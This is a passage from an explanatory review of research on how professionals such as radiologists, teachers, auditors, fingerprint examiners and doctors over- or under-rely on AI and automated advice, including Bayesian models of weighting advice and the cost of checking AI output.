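The researchers take this to mean that teachers let harsh AI marks stand because they see the AI as competent and accountable. But the ratings conflict with this explanation. If the AI label lowered perceived ability, perceived ability can help widen the gap only if teachers left more of the error in place when they thought the source less able, which is the opposite of what the researchers propose. Teachers also gave the ratings after grading, so they may have adjusted their opinion of the source to fit what they had just done. The researchers themselves call the analysis suggestive.

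They also propose that harshness makes a grader look competent. This would fit the smaller difference in perceived ability when the mark was harsh, and older research suggests people often see negative critics as clever. The proposal might explain why a harsh AI lost less credibility than a lenient one, but not why teachers deferred to it more than to a colleague they rated higher.

For lenient errors, all five beliefs had significant effects in the other direction. Teachers rated the AI lower than the colleague, and lower ratings were associated with fuller correction. The explanation is at least consistent with the ratings for these errors, but the label made no significant difference overall.

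The AI label had its largest effects on harsh marks among teachers in these groups:

| Group | Extra gap under the AI label |
|---|---|
| Humanities teachers | 0.53 |
| Teachers with high technological literacy, by their own rating | 0.49 |
| Teachers under 51 | 0.46 |
| Teachers with a master's degree or doctorate | 0.44 |

The effect was close to zero among older teachers, science and mathematics teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree and those less confident with technology. It did not vary significantly with years of teaching. Goulas and colleagues warn that some of the differences between groups, including the one by age, are uncertain. Even so, the results give schools little reason to assume that their most technically confident teachers will be the best at catching an AI's mistakes.

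Physicians' opinions of advice also don't reliably predict whether they use it. In *Do as AI Say*, Susanne Gaube and colleagues (2021) showed chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, along with diagnostic advice that was sometimes wrong. Human experts had written all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as AI-generated. The radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when it had the AI label, while the other physicians did not. Yet wrong advice made diagnoses significantly less accurate regardless of its label.

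Those radiologists' diagnoses show that AI misled them, although a hospital that surveyed them might conclude that they were too suspicious of AI for that to happen. Wrong advice from a supposed human expert also did harm, so the experiment is evidence of overreliance on advice in general rather than on AI in particular. The teachers' results for harsh marks, however, show some additional deference to the AI label.

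### Fingerprint examiners and the order of a list

A computer can also influence a professional without recommending an answer. When police find a fingerprint at a crime scene, software searches a database and lists the most similar prints, starting with the closest match. An examiner then compares these candidates with the print from the scene and decides whether any came from the same finger.

Itiel Dror and colleagues (2012), in *The Impact of Human–Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science*, tested whether the order of prints in a list affects examiners' decisions. They slipped 3,680 lists into the normal casework of 23 examiners, 160 for each examiner, and varied the position of the matching print. Each list required 15 comparisons, for a total of 55,200.

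The matching print's position on the list affected how often examiners wrongly excluded it or called the comparison inconclusive. Examiners were also more likely to declare a false match with a print near the top, sometimes when the true match was further down. A false match can implicate an innocent person, and when the true match is also on the list, the examiner has missed the right person as well.

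Examiners have good reason to start with the candidates that the software ranks highest, because these are more likely to match. But an examiner who expects a match near the top may accept weaker similarities there, then look less carefully at the rest. The software does not explicitly identify the first print as a match, so if a court asked whether the examiner had followed a computer's recommendation, the examiner could truthfully say that there was none.

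### Whether unmotivated participants explain the results

Many experiments on automation bias recruit students or online workers. They may have little reason to care about the answer and may not know enough to check the advice, so accepting it is an easy way to finish. A sceptic could doubt that the results apply to professionals, who have the skill and a reason to check recommendations.

In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) reviewed 37 studies of explainable AI, meaning systems that give reasons for their outputs. They criticised the field for testing tools without a realistic context and too seldom on the people who would use them. They also give a reason to expect experts to behave differently, since a clinician can often choose a treatment directly from the patient's data and so depends less on the system's explanation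 of a particular recommendation.

However, studies of experts also have conflicting results. Ziadeh and Knoche found that some researchers reported automation bias and others did not, even when the AI proposed one answer and a domain expert accepted or rejected it. They conclude that nobody yet understands why some users defer to an AI while others avoid it. An error rate measured in students may therefore be badly wrong for professionals, but the conflicting results are no reason to assume that the professionals' rate is close to zero.

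Poor motivation also cannot fully explain the students' own errors. Skitka's participants were all earning course credit, and those with and without the computer aid reported similar effort. Yet on the same events, students without the aid missed only 3%, while those with it missed 41%. The students were evidently able and willing to watch the gauges when they had no aid to rely on, though low motivation may have made it more tempting to leave the job to the aid when they had one.

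Lack of skill is even less likely to explain the professionals' errors. The pilots knew that a single message did not establish a fire, and the teachers only had to count correct answers. *Augmentation or erosion?* also reports overreliance among specialists reading mammograms, and *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* reports it among physicians using a language model.

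Motivation is harder to rule out in the teacher experiment. The survey took a median of 7.2 minutes, the student was invented, and the only incentive was a €0.50 donation to charity for each completed survey. Teachers might take more care over a real pupil's mark, but they might take less at the end of an evening of grading, without a list showing which answers are right. Goulas and colleagues accept that real conditions could change the result in either direction.

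The fingerprint study is the best evidence against this part of the objection, because the examiners saw the altered lists during their ordinary work and had their usual reasons to be careful. The lists were also a kind of output that examiners see every day, whereas the pilots faced a rare emergency and the teachers an unfamiliar grader.

There is also evidence from outside experiments, in cases where lives were at stake. Jovchevski and colleagues describe how US Patriot missile crews fired on a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 during the 2003 Iraq War, killing three aircrew. Investigators found that the operators had followed the system's classification of the aircraft as threats even though they had seen that some of its displays were wrong. Such accidents show that the risk of serious consequences does not always prevent overreliance. They cannot show how common overreliance is,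 because no one investigates the many occasions when an operator correctly overruled the system and nothing happened.

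## How one reviewer can both underweight AI and be misled by it

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports both discounting and overreliance in the same group of 227 professional radiologists. The radiologists gave the AI's output too little weight, yet on many X-rays they would have done better without it. Most experiments on the two problems tested different people, which left open the possibility that some reviewers discount AI and others rely on it too much. Agarwal and colleagues first released the study in 2023 and revised it in August 2026.

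### Two kinds of help with an X-ray

The radiologists always saw a chest X-ray. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The history included the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 neural network that gives a probability for each of a list of medical conditions. The radiologists knew that it used only the X-ray, and they looked at 50 example X-rays with its outputs before they started.

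For each patient, they stated the probability of each condition and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main results cover two broad findings, airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lungs) and cardiomediastinal abnormality (something unusual about the heart or the centre of the chest).

The X-rays came from 324 past patients at Stanford. Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers asked five experienced chest specialists at another hospital to judge every patient from the X-ray and the history. The researchers counted a finding as present if the specialists' average probability was above 50%, so accuracy in this study means agreement with the specialists' combined judgment.

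Most of the radiologists (159) saw each patient only once. Another 33, at a Vietnamese hospital group, read the same 60 patients' X-rays in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings so they could forget the cases. The other 35 read 50 patients' X-rays without AI and then again with it. Only these two groups, 68 people, assessed the same X-rays with and without AI, so the researchers used them to study how people combine an AI's output with their own judgment.

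### Better advice without better answers

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, as measured by the area under the curve (AUC). AUC is the chance that a reader gives a higher probability to a random X-ray with the finding than to a random one without it. The AI scored 0.85, and the researchers estimated that an ideal combination of AI and radiologist would score 0.88.

The AI moved the radiologists' stated probabilities about 18% closer to its predictions, but their answers did not improve on average. Error here is the distance between the stated probability and the panel's verdict, which is 0 or 1. The average error was 0.226 with the X-ray alone. Adding the AI raised it by 0.003, which was not statistically significant, while adding the clinical history reduced it by 4%.

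Low effort is an unlikely explanation. Offering some radiologists a $120 bonus for accuracy made no significant difference, and the radiologists in the study were about as accurate as those who had originally read the X-rays at Stanford.

The average effect combines improvements in some cases with declines in others. Radiologists did better with the AI when it was confident that a finding was absent, and worse when its prediction was near the middle of the range. Radiologists who were unsure on their own also did better with the AI, while those who had been confident that a finding was absent did worse. Someone who used the AI perfectly would not show this pattern, because extra information cannot make a perfect reasoner's decisions worse on average.

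The AI's lead over the radiologists depends on who defines the right answer. When the researchers replaced the panel with the average view of the other participants, the AI beat only 43% to 48% of the radiologists. Participants may share habits that the panel does not, which would favour them on this measure. The finding that AI advice did not help is more robust, since the advice made the radiologists slightly worse on these alternative standards.

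Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed data from the same 227 radiologists on 15 assessments, counting an answer as correct if it was on the same side of 50% as the panel's. Accuracy was 90.09% without AI and 90.61% with it. Radiologists gained more from AI if they were less accurate on their own or, among those of similar ability, if their average confidence was closer to their actual accuracy. A difference of one standard deviation in these traits was associated with about 0.7 and 0.5 percentage points of extra improvement, respectively. The confidence result is less certain, and it narrowly missed statistical significance when every radiologist counted equally (p = 0.054).

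### A model with two mistakes

To explain the pattern, Agarwal and colleagues use a model of how people revise a probability. It works with odds, so a probability of 70% becomes odds of 70 to 30, or 2.33. Bayes' rule says to multiply these odds by the likelihood ratio of the new evidence. For an AI's output, this is how many times more likely the output would be if the finding were present than if it were absent. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and the model then gives each part a weight:

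log posterior odds = *b* × (log likelihood ratio of the AI signal) + *d* × (log odds from one's own reading)

A perfect reasoner has *b* = *d* = 1 and uses the correct likelihood ratio. The researchers look for two departures from this.

Automation neglect (*b* < *d* in the model) means giving the AI's information too little weight relative to one's own. The researchers call the reverse, *b* > *d*, "automation bias", but the behavioural definition of that term is accepting automated output instead of checking it. A radiologist who skips part of an X-ray because the AI flagged nothing there shows automation bias in the behavioural sense, but in the model this might appear only as a poorer reading by the radiologist, with *b* still below *d*. Another radiologist might examine the whole X-ray carefully and still give the AI too much weight, so that *b* > *d*.

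Signal dependence neglect means treating the AI's reading and one's own as independent evidence when both rest on the same facts. If a radiologist and an AI both suspect pneumonia because of the same shadow, the AI's agreement adds less evidence than an independent sign would. A radiologist who overlooks this gives the AI's output the likelihood ratio it would have for someone who had not seen the X-ray.

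### One reviewer at 82%

Suppose a reviewer's own reading gives a 70% probability that a finding is present. Taken alone, the AI's output has a likelihood ratio of 4. With *b* = 0.5 and *d* = 1, the reviewer treats this ratio as only 4^0.5 = 2. The odds rise from 2.33 to 4.67, and the reviewer reports a probability of about 82%.

Whether that is too low or too high depends on how much the AI's output adds to what the reviewer already knows.

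| What the AI's output adds | Correct likelihood ratio | Correct probability | Reviewer reports | Mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entirely new evidence | 4 | 90% | 82% | Moves too little |
| Mostly evidence the reviewer has already used | 1.5 | 78% | 82% | Moves too far |
| A reason for doubt, given what the reviewer has seen | 0.8 | 65% | 82% | Moves the wrong way |

The reviewer relies on the AI too little in the first row and too much in the second, despite having the same habits and seeing the same output. These errors can change decisions. If the reviewer recommends treatment only when the probability is above 80%, then by double-counting evidence in the second row, they recommend treatment that neither their own reading nor the correct probability would justify.

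The third row is less intuitive. Suppose one X-ray in seven shows the finding, close to the 14.7% in the radiology study, and a well-calibrated AI gives a particular X-ray a 40% probability of showing it. The odds have risen from 1/6 to 2/3, a likelihood ratio of 4. For someone who knows nothing else, 40% is therefore a reason to suspect the finding. But the reviewer has seen a suspicious shadow, and the AI may usually give X-rays like this one 80%. If so, 40% is low, and the reviewer should become less confident.

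This helps explain why uncertain predictions did the most harm. When the AI gave probabilities between 20% and 60%, the radiologists raised their own on average, whereas the researchers estimated that a perfect reasoner would have lowered them.

Automation neglect cannot cause this harm on its own. A reviewer with *b* below 1, *d* equal to 1 and the correct likelihood ratio always updates in the right direction, but too little. So if the AI changes that reviewer's decision, the new decision is the one a perfect reasoner would make. Signal dependence neglect can cause the harm because it can make a reviewer update too far or in the wrong direction.

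### What the radiologists' answers imply

Agarwal and colleagues fitted three versions of the model to the radiologists who read the same X-rays with and without AI. The version in which radiologists ignore the overlap fitted best by a wide margin. Its estimates were *b* = 0.26 and *d* = 0.88, so the radiologists showed both automation neglect and signal dependence neglect. When *b* is 0.26, a likelihood ratio of 4 has the effect of a ratio of about 1.4.

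Such strong underweighting hides much of the double-counting. With the estimated weights, the hypothetical reviewer would report about 75%, which is too low even in the second row of the table. That estimate would be too high only if the correct likelihood ratio were below about 1.3. However, when a reviewer moves in the wrong direction, underweighting makes the move smaller without reversing it.

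The researchers also sorted the radiologists' cases by comparing the AI's evidence taken alone with what it added to the radiologist's own reading.

| AI evidence taken alone, compared with what it really added | Share of cases | Change in average error with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Same direction, and no stronger | 25.1% | −0.095 |
| Same direction, but stronger | 52.4% | +0.032 |
| Opposite direction | 22.5% | +0.042 |

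Weighted by their shares of cases, the three changes add up to an increase of about 0.002. The AI gave a large benefit in a quarter of cases, but small losses in the rest offset almost all of that benefit.

The sorting relies on a machine-learning estimate of what a perfect reasoner would conclude from both readings. Nobody can observe what a radiologist noticed in an X-ray, so the researchers inferred it from the probabilities the radiologist stated without AI. If those probabilities don't reflect something the radiologist noticed and the AI also detected, the estimate of what the AI added will be wrong.

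The estimated size of the automation neglect also depends on treating the stated probabilities as accurate. People use probability scales differently, so a finding that one radiologist rates at 90% may be present only 70% of the time. When the researchers converted each radiologist's own readings into the actual frequency of the finding before estimating the weights, the estimates became *b* = 0.60 and *d* = 0.64. These weights are nearly equal, so much of the apparent neglect may come from how radiologists express confidence in their own readings. The version that ignores overlap still fitted best.

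On average, radiologists lowered their probability for a finding when the AI gave it a very low probability. This does not fit the idea that fear of liability might lead them to raise their probabilities when the AI's are higher than theirs but never to lower them.

Neither estimate is evidence of algorithm aversion, because the study had no human adviser for comparison and only 16% of the radiologists thought the tool was inaccurate.

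### Following the advice one agrees with

In the model, each reviewer gives the AI's advice a fixed weight, but people might give more weight to advice they like. Selective adherence means following algorithmic advice mainly when it matches what one already believes. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) tested for it in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, which reports three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Some read that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had.

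| Experiment | Participants | More adherence to the algorithm than to the expert? | Selective adherence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 605 | No | Not tested |
| 2 | 904 | No | Yes, for both kinds of adviser |
| 3 | 1,345 civil servants | No | No |

In the second experiment, participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. This tendency was about equally strong whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert.

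The civil servants, the only sample recruited from the profession concerned, did not show the pattern. They took part soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which public authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result, and the experiment cannot separate the scandal's effect from other differences between civil servants and the earlier participants.

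The experiments also provide only narrow evidence on automation bias. They tested whether participants deferred more to an algorithm than to an expert, and found that they did not. Participants could still have followed wrong predictions from both too readily, as the physicians did with wrong advice on chest X-rays.

Another Dutch experiment did find that professionals prefer advice they agree with. In *'Just like I thought'* (2023), police officers used a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system, and they trusted and followed its recommendations when these matched their intuitive professional judgement. Explaining the recommendations had no effect on trust. *'Just like I thought'* concludes that officers may catch faulty recommendations, but that an officer's bias will be hard for a fair system to correct.

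However, plain underweighting can look like selective adherence. Suppose the same invented reviewer, with a 70% reading and *b* = 0.5, receives independent AI evidence that points the other way, with a likelihood ratio of 1/4. The correct probability falls to 37%, but the reviewer's falls only to 54%, so the reviewer still answers yes to a yes-or-no question. An observer would see the reviewer accept the AI's advice when it agrees and reject it when it disagrees, although the reviewer gave both the same weight. To show selective adherence in the stricter sense, a study has to find that the weight rises when the advice is welcome.

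Changing only the teacher's ethnicity comes closer to such a test, because the prediction and the other evidence stay the same. Even so, participants may have started with a lower opinion of the minority teacher and then given the prediction its usual weight. The teacher would be treated unfairly either way, but the remedies differ, because a rule about how to use the algorithm would do little to change an opinion that someone formed before consulting it.

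### Giving each case to one or the other

If reviewers are bad at combining AI advice with their own judgment, an organisation might do better not to ask them to. Agarwal and colleagues calculated whether the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist with AI should decide each case if a hospital can look at the AI's prediction first. They set the cost of a radiologist's time at $10 per patient and varied the cost of missing a finding.

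For airspace opacity, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed finding costs less than $100. As that cost rises, radiologists should decide more cases, up to 51%, and read most of those without AI. The AI should still decide the other 49% even when the cost of a radiologist's time hardly matters, because its answers on those cases are better.

These results arose because the AI's effect on radiologists depended on how confident it was. It improved their answers mainly when it was confident that a finding was absent, and in those cases the AI alone did better still. When the AI was uncertain, radiologists did better than the AI, but seeing its prediction made their answers worse. A radiologist with AI is therefore the best choice in few cases, and the researchers conclude that radiologists should mostly work "next to as opposed to with AI".

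This conclusion relies on the observed performance of each option, not on the estimates of *b* and *d*. It also depends on the diagnostic standard and on treating one finding at a time. An X-ray can show several problems, and a radiologist who has to open it to look for one of them saves little time when the AI handles another. Radiologists might also read differently if they knew that the AI had handled the easy cases. The shares of cases would probably differ with a stronger AI than this 2019 model.

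The researchers add the condition that reviewers' mistakes in using the AI cannot be corrected. They calculated that a perfect reasoner should see the AI's prediction in most cases once a missed finding costs well over $100. Even at $10,000, the AI would decide 21% of cases alone, but only because the perfect reasoner would reach the same decision and the hospital could save the fee. Keeping the radiologists and the AI apart therefore compensates for how these radiologists used it, and better training could make the separation unnecessary.

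### Correcting only one of the mistakes

Training that only persuades reviewers to trust AI more could make their reports less accurate. In the second row of the reviewer's table, the AI mostly repeats evidence the reviewer has already used. With *b* = 0.5, the reviewer reports 82% when the correct answer is 78%. If training raises *b* to 1 without teaching the reviewer about overlap, the reviewer reports 90%, which triples the error. The best *b* for this case is about 0.29.

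Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, work out when this happens. They imagine the evidence in a case as a set of cues, some of which both the person and the AI have. In their notation, λ is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has, and β is the person's trust in the AI, with 1 as full weight. For someone who ignores the overlap completely, AI advice can reduce accuracy only if

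λ > 1 − β/2

An AI can make a fully trusting person worse off only if that person already has more than half of its cues. For a person with β = 0.5, the threshold is three quarters. The AI must also be weak enough that its few new cues don't make up for the double-counting. If 90% of its cues overlap with the person's, a fully trusting person is worse off when the AI's evidence is less than 80% as informative as their own. With β = 0.5, that threshold falls to 60%.

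The loss formula in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) implies the same halfway point for a fully trusting person estimating a quantity. The formula's penalty for double-counting is proportional to the overlap.

Low trust also has drawbacks. In Kong and colleagues' model, it protects people from a weak, repetitive AI but leads them to underuse the evidence from a strong one, so the AI alone overtakes the assisted person sooner. The best level of trust therefore depends on the tool and the task, and a general instruction to trust AI more or less will be wrong in some cases.

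They tested the model on data from online workers, not professionals, who answered multiple-choice questions and then saw a response from one of two 2024 language models. The workers gave the AI about 29% of the weight it deserved, close to the radiologists' *b* of 0.26, although the two figures come from different models. Unlike the radiologists, the workers did not seem to completely ignore the overlap between the AI's evidence and their own. But only about 7% to 13% of the AI's evidence overlapped with theirs, so the data are weak evidence of how well they allowed for it. A radiologist and an AI looking at the same image probably share much more evidence.

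More trust would have helped these workers only with the stronger model, GPT-4o. When a simulated rule picked whichever answer was more likely to be right, the worker's or the AI's, accuracy rose by 2.6 percentage points. With the weaker Llama-3.1-8b, the same rule did 1.4 points worse than the workers, probably because the workers could read the AI's reasoning and spot some of its mistakes. Kong and colleagues also suggest training the AI to supply what people tend to miss.

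Underweighting may shrink without special training. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as their hospital system introduced an approved AI tool for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings at first and 12% by the second year.

The radiologists' increased agreement with the AI seems to reflect growing trust, but it is an improvement only if they were rejecting correct flags before. They could also have begun to accept more false alarms. In the opposite kind of disagreement, a radiologist diagnosed a clot that the AI had not found. In 54% of follow-up scans taken within 30 days of such a disagreement, the radiologist and the AI agreed that there was no clot. Some of the original diagnoses may have been wrong, but treatment can also clear a clot in that time.

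## Task complexity and the cost of checking the AI

When an AI tool marks a possible blood clot on a lung scan, a radiologist can check the mark by looking at that spot. Checking takes much longer when the tool marks nothing, because the radiologist has to search the whole scan to find out whether it missed a clot.

Researchers often link reliance on AI to the complexity of the task, but they use the word for three different things:

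- **Difficulty** is how likely the person is to get the answer wrong without help.
- **Uncertainty** is how far the available facts leave the right answer open, even to an ideal reasoner.
- **Checking cost** is the time and effort needed to find out whether a given AI output is right.

A task can be high on one of these and low on another.

| Task | Difficult for the person? | Right answer uncertain? | AI's answer costly to check? |
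|---|---|---|---|
| Marking five answers with a key | No | No | No |
| Finding one duplicated payment among 50,000 | Yes | No | No, once the AI points to it |
| Summarising 300 pages of simple letters | No, but slow | No | Yes, because something may be missing |
| Forecasting a patent's sales for ten years | Yes | Yes | Nobody can check it for years |

Skipping a check can be sensible when the check costs more than it saves. Suppose an AI is wrong on 2% of files, each undetected error costs $1,000, and a check would catch four errors in five. Checking then saves an average of $16 per file (0.02 × 0.8 × $1,000). If the reviewer's time costs $60 an hour, a five-minute check costs $5 and is worth making, but an hour-long check costs $60 and is not. Even an ideal reviewer would skip the long check and let some errors stand. An actual reviewer may weigh the check differently, because someone else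 may bear the $1,000 loss or because the reviewer misjudges how often the AI is wrong.

### Checking cost as a cause of automation bias

Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, suggested that automation bias has more to do with how hard the automation is to verify than with doing several tasks at once. They searched research from 1983 to 2015 and found 40 relevant papers, only six of them from health care. They included a study only if its participants could have checked the automation and done the task by hand. They rated how complex the checking was in each task. Where people with a single task showed automation bias, the task was usually a diagnosis and the checking was complex.

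The explanation is plausible because a doctor who wants to verify a drug alert may have to compare a patient's conditions, allergies and test results with a reference book, and accepting the alert avoids that work. But the review compared different studies, and tasks that are complex to check probably differ from simple ones in other ways too. Few of the studies reported whether people made significantly more errors with the automation than without it.

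A later experiment from the same group gave the idea only partial support. In *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019) asked 120 Australian medical students in their final two years to prescribe lists of medicines in a simulated computer system. One medicine on each list was dangerous for the patient. Short lists had three medicines, while long ones had eight and more patient details to compare.

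The system sometimes gave correct alerts, sometimes gave none, and sometimes missed the dangerous medicine and flagged a harmless one. The researchers controlled the alerts without using a real AI. The students could open a drug reference inside the system. They knew the alerts could be wrong and that they should trust the reference instead.

Fewer students looked up the dangerous medicine when the alerts were faulty than when there were no alerts. Those who did not look it up were more likely to prescribe it. But the length of the list did not significantly affect whether students opened the relevant page. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, another report on the experiment, found that complexity had no effect on automation bias errors either, although the researchers had expected one.

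Complexity did affect the share of their time that the students spent reading the drug reference, which was 33.6% with short lists and 19.5% with long ones. Based on the median time for each kind of list, that is very roughly 55 seconds for three medicines and 63 seconds for eight. The students therefore seem to have spent about the same time checking regardless of the number of medicines.

Many students also opened the right page and still made the error. With faulty alerts, 46% missed the dangerous medicine despite opening the page containing the warning, compared with 35% without alerts. Of the students who looked up the medicine that the system had wrongly flagged, 45.9% still withheld it.

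Mental overload does not explain these errors well. In a separate analysis of the experiment, students who missed the dangerous medicine experienced less mental load than those who caught it, perhaps because they checked less. The experiment is a weaker test of checking effort than it looks, because a long list required more checks but each one still began with opening a single page.

### Harder photographs

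Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021), in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, varied the difficulty of an estimation task. Their participants were about 1,500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, not professional reviewers. Each worker estimated the number of people in each of ten photographs, which showed between 15 and 5,000 people, then saw advice and estimated again. The researchers attributed the advice either to an algorithm trained on 5,000 images or to the average guess of 5,000 other people. In the first two experiments, the advice was always the correct number.

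In the first experiment, 530 workers gave advice 0.15 more weight on hard photographs than on easy ones. Labelling the advice as algorithmic raised its weight by about 0.11 overall, and the label's effect was 0.036 larger on hard photographs (95% confidence interval 0.004 to 0.068). This difference was almost the same in the other two experiments. Difficulty therefore mainly made people use advice more, whatever its source, and the additional shift towards algorithms was about a quarter as large.

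The workers were sensible to use more advice on hard photographs, since their own estimates were worse and the advice was right. To see how people handled bad advice, the researchers doubled the correct number in half the cases in the third experiment. Workers gave accurate advice about 0.11 more weight than doubled advice, and they penalised an algorithm slightly more than a crowd for being wrong. But the published coefficients imply that the 0.11 gap shrank by 0.146 on hard photographs, which would eliminate it. The workers apparently relied more on advice when they were least able to tell whether it was good.

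Difficulty may not be the only reason. Advice about the hard photographs would also have taken much more work to check, since anyone can count 15 people but almost nobody will count 5,000.

Bogert and colleagues acknowledge that earlier studies reached different conclusions. In one, difficulty had no effect on the preference for algorithms, and in another, people relied on algorithms less as tasks became harder. Uncertainty may explain some of the disagreement. A good algorithm can correctly count the people in a photograph, but even the best algorithm can get a forecast wrong. In 2020, Berkeley Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti found that people become more reluctant to use algorithms as uncertainty rises.

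### A patent of uncertain value

Auditors often have to judge estimates that nobody can confirm at the time. Ulla and Commerford (2023), in *Reliance on Algorithmic Estimates*, tested whether auditors' reliance on software under uncertainty depends on whether they think the software can learn. The University of Illinois's summary reports that *The Accounting Review* has since published the study.

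In the first experiment, 100 auditors with an average of 7.5 years in public accounting reviewed an invented oil and gas company that owned a patent on drilling technology. The company had recorded a $13.2 million loss in the patent's value. The audit firm's valuation system implied a loss $10.5 million larger, mainly because its forecast for the patent's revenue growth was lower.

Some auditors read that the system used learning algorithms, which adapt and improve over time, and others read that its algorithms were static. The system's estimate was the same in both versions. The auditors also saw four forecasts of natural gas prices, an important influence on the patent's value. The researchers varied the uncertainty by making the forecasts either follow a steady path or diverge widely, but kept the average for each year the same.

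In the second experiment, 145 online participants with business degrees played the role of an accounting manager. They estimated the patent's value, saw a system's estimate, which was 20% below their own, and then revised their answer.

| Gas price forecasts | Auditors' adjustment: learning system | Auditors' adjustment: static system | Online participants' weight on advice: learning | Online participants' weight on advice: static |
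|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | $5.74 million | $6.73 million | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Diverging | $6.59 million | $4.97 million | 0.75 | 0.63 |

When the forecasts diverged, the auditors adopted about 63% of the learning system's proposed correction and 47% of the static system's. The type of system made no significant difference when the forecasts were steady. The online participants also preferred a learning system under uncertainty.

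The evidence from the auditors is weak, though. The difference under high uncertainty had a p-value of 0.06 in a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. A conventional two-tailed test would give about 0.12. The result for the online participants was stronger, but they were not auditors.

The two groups also reached the preference differently. As uncertainty rose, the auditors seemed to rely less on the static system, whereas the online participants relied more on the learning one. Ulla and Commerford suggest that the online participants felt attached to their own estimates and moved away from them only when the software seemed especially well suited to the task. The auditors had not made their own estimate and were choosing between the client's figure and the system's.

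Both groups responded to a description of the learning system and saw no evidence that it had been more accurate. A system that learns from past prices may still be unable to predict an unusual future. Because the patent had no known correct value, the experiments also cannot show which auditors relied on the system too much.

### More detail from the specialist

An explanation can make advice easier to check by setting out its assumptions, but it also gives the reviewer more to read. In *Evidence Specificity and Auditors' Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists*, Commerford and Holman (2022) tested the effect on 98 audit managers who averaged about seven years' experience.

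The managers reviewed a fictional insurer that had set aside $560 million for claims. Their firm's specialist put the figure at $588 million because it forecast more driving after the pandemic, and so more accidents, than the insurer did. Some managers read that the specialist was a group of people, and others that it was an AI system. The specialist's memo briefly outlined the method, and some versions added a section on the factors behind the driving forecast.

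| Memo | Average adjustment, human specialists | Average adjustment, AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Brief | $19.20 million | $12.76 million |
| Detailed | $15.74 million | $16.66 million |

With the brief memo, the managers proposed significantly larger adjustments when the advice came from people, which is algorithm aversion in the strict sense. With the detailed memo, the source of the advice made no significant difference. Commerford and Holman argue that managers judge advice by its reasoning when they can examine it, and fall back on who gave it when they have little to examine.

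They also conclude that detail raised reliance on the system and lowered reliance on the human specialists. The averages moved in those directions, but neither change was statistically significant. Only the gap under the brief memo is reasonably well supported. A firm could not assume from this experiment that longer explanations will make its auditors trust its software more, and more trust would be undesirable when the software is wrong.

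### Checking what a language model has written

The auditors were checking one estimate, whereas a language model can produce pages of text in which any sentence may be wrong, and the wrong sentences read as smoothly as the correct ones.

Doctors missed many such errors in a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore–Washington area handled 18 patient messages with AI-generated draft replies, four of which contained errors. According to epocrates, the physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and 13 to 15 of the 20 did not deal with the errors adequately. If that range is per error, the physicians corrected each error only about 25% to 35% of the time. Medical Economics reports that all but one sent at least one reply containing an error.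 Yet 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

Replies to patients are usually short, so length is unlikely to be the main reason. Some errors may have been hard to check for another reason, such as the need to search the patient's record. The reported results also leave out physicians writing without AI, who would have made some mistakes too.

Human review works much better in some settings. *For the record*, a 2026 review of software that drafts clinical notes, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. A doctor who has just spoken to the patient can often recognise a wrong word from memory, which makes checking easier. Omissions are harder to find because nothing on the page looks wrong. In one simulation, clinicians still needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft.

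When a document contains AI legal research, some checks can take much longer than others. Davies (2026), a practising lawyer, explains in *Sending your lawyer AI research could increase your legal bill* that a reader may feel reassured after finding a cited case on a court's website, but has to read it closely to see whether the judge said what the chatbot claims. Suppose a memo cites 20 cases, and each takes one minute to find and 15 minutes to read. Confirming that they all exist would take 20 minutes, and reading them would take five hours.

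Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, argues that lawyers have a duty to verify AI output, and that doing so often uses up most of the time the AI saves. This is a legal argument, not a measurement, and it applies to lawyers who do all the checking their duties require. Some skip even a one-minute check. In 2023, a Manhattan judge sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented.

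Courts worldwide have since issued more than 2,000 decisions involving material fabricated by AI, according to a database cited in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026). Most concern people representing themselves. The count can't be used to calculate how often lawyers catch false citations, because nobody knows how many they removed before filing. It probably also understates the errors that are hard to check, since an opponent can expose an invented case much more easily than a real one that is subtly misdescribed.

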